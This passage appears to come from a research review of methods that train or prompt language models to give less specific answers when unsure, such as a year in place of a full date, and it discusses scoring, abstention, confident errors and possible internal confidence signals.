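Cutting dates to the year raised Ministral's accuracy on dates from 38% to 75%, so many of the dates marked wrong contained the right year. Some of them may have been correct, because the scoring also rejects a full date when Wikidata records only the year. Still, the model often gave a full date when it reliably knew only part of it.

The three smaller models did better after training than with the best fixed level of specificity, although the lead for LFM on dates is negligible. This suggests that they learned to vary the level from question to question. But the trained models could also abstain more often, while the fixed-level program kept the original model's abstentions, so some of the gain may come from better abstention.

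The gains also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, all four trained models would score lower than the originals on places, and Qwen would also score lower on dates.

### Coarser answers when confidence is low

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on new kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Before training, LFM answered that Jean Racine wrote the *Henriade*, a poem by Voltaire. After training, it answered that a French author wrote it.

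For each question, they had another language model judge whether the trained model's answer was coarser than the original model's. They then compared the quarter of questions on which the original model was least confident, measured by the token probabilities of its answer, with the quarter on which it was most confident. Across the four models and three datasets, the odds of a coarser answer were between 1.3 and 11.3 times as high in the least confident quarter as in the most confident one. If a model gave coarser answers to 10% of the questions in the most confident quarter, a ratio of 11.3 would mean it did so for about 56% of those in the least confident quarter.

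The link remained after controlling for the length and specificity of the original answer, although it was no longer clear for some models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. So the smaller models did not simply learn to be vaguer about everything, and even Gemma tended to make its answers less specific where it had been less sure.

But Gemma also lost much of its caution. On the new relations in Yona and colleagues' GRANOLA-EQ questions, its answers changed as follows:

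| Gemma's answers | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Trained | 36% | 61% | 3% |

Ellinger and Groh rank a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more specific one wins. By this rule, the original Gemma won 1,103 comparisons with the trained model. In 916 of them, the original abstained and the trained model gave a wrong answer.

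They suggest that the fixed requirement of 16 out of 20 samples may have encouraged Gemma to answer too often. The choice of people in the training data may also have contributed. Gemma's samples about famous people usually agreed, so only 105 of its 4,339 targets for these questions were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Gemma therefore had few examples of when to abstain, and the test questions were often about more obscure subjects. Adding questions about obscure people to the training data would test this explanation.

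### Confident errors and empty answers

A confidence threshold doesn't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. At a threshold of 75, Cukor's biography still gave his date of death as 11 August 1993, but he died in January 1983. All 20 of Gemma's samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898 instead of 1893. After training, Gemma dropped the day and month but kept the wrong year.

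In another case, Gemma named Nairobi all 20 times as the place where Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died. He died in Mombasa, so "Kenya" would have been correct, but because all the samples agreed, there was no reason to choose the less specific answer. This error looks like those that Cheang and colleagues traced to real associations between a person and a place.

The opposite danger is an answer that is true but useless. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama to rewrite claims to match a requested level of confidence, and tested it on the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. The model kept the year at a moderate level, but at a higher one it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

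Goren and colleagues tested usefulness by having language models compare 100 of their coarsened texts with the originals. The judges preferred the coarsened text in 58 cases and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. For GPT-5.2's texts, however, they preferred the original by 12 to 3, with five ties. Because GPT-5.2's drafts contained fewer errors, the lost detail often mattered more than the corrections. On biographies, coarsening also had its largest advantage over deletion with GPT-5.2.

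Ellinger and Groh compared their models with a template that gives a trivially correct answer, such as "was written by an author". Under their ranking rule, the template won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training. Qwen was the only trained model that did better than always answering "I don't know". A rule that ranks any true statement above any error will favour empty answers, so a fair test must also reward informative answers, as the utility measures do.

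### Outputs and internal states

None of these methods reads a model's hidden states, and most get the levels of generality from somewhere else:

| Method | Basis for confidence | Source of the coarser answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Agreement among 100 samples | GPT-4o's description of a set of answers |
| Goren and colleagues | The model's stated confidence | The model's own rewriting |
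| Huang and colleagues | Support in the evidence | One proposed rewrite per claim |
| Ellinger and Groh | Agreement among 20 samples and recognition | Date rules, Wikidata and prepared answers |

If all of a model's samples are German cities, Ellinger and Groh's method can use Wikidata to turn them into "Germany" even if the model doesn't link those cities to the country. They acknowledge that their training targets may therefore contain information the model did not have. In Goren and colleagues' method, the model has to supply the link itself, but it is given the claim to generalize. It can therefore turn "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" into "Marie Curie was born in Poland" by knowing where Warsaw is, even if it knows nothing about Curie.

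Ellinger and Groh's trained models provide the best evidence of an internal signal. They answer without access to samples, yet their answers tend to be less specific where the original model was less certain. Something in their hidden states must therefore vary with that uncertainty before they commit to a level of detail. This could still be a single signal of how familiar the person is. A model could give a full date for very familiar people, a year for less familiar ones and a century for the rest, without separately representing its confidence in the year.

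To distinguish these possibilities, one could compare two groups of people who are equally familiar to the model. In the first group, the cities the original model samples for each person are all in one country, and in the second, they are in several. A model that relies only on familiarity should make its answers equally general for both groups, whereas one with separate confidence in the country should name the country only for the first.

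An internal signal could also make coarsening faster, because the system would not need dozens of samples or a long series of rewrites. Goren and colleagues' method increased the time gpt-oss-20b took to answer from 8.5 to 80 seconds. But the system would need a separate reading for each level of specificity, and it would need those readings before the model names a city or a day. It would also need calibration data on how often answers with a given reading are right.

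To steer a model this way, researchers would need a direction that makes its answer less specific without making it refuse. The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown entities move a model between answering and refusing, and there is no evidence yet that they can make it name a country instead of a city. Ellinger and Groh's models would be a good place to look for such a direction. Researchers could compare a trained model's hidden states when it gives a full date and when it gives only a year, then add the difference to the original model's hidden states at increasing strengths. If the day disappears first, then the month and then the year, the direction controls how specific the answer is. If the model goes straight from a full date to "I don't know", the direction is probably just another refusal direction.
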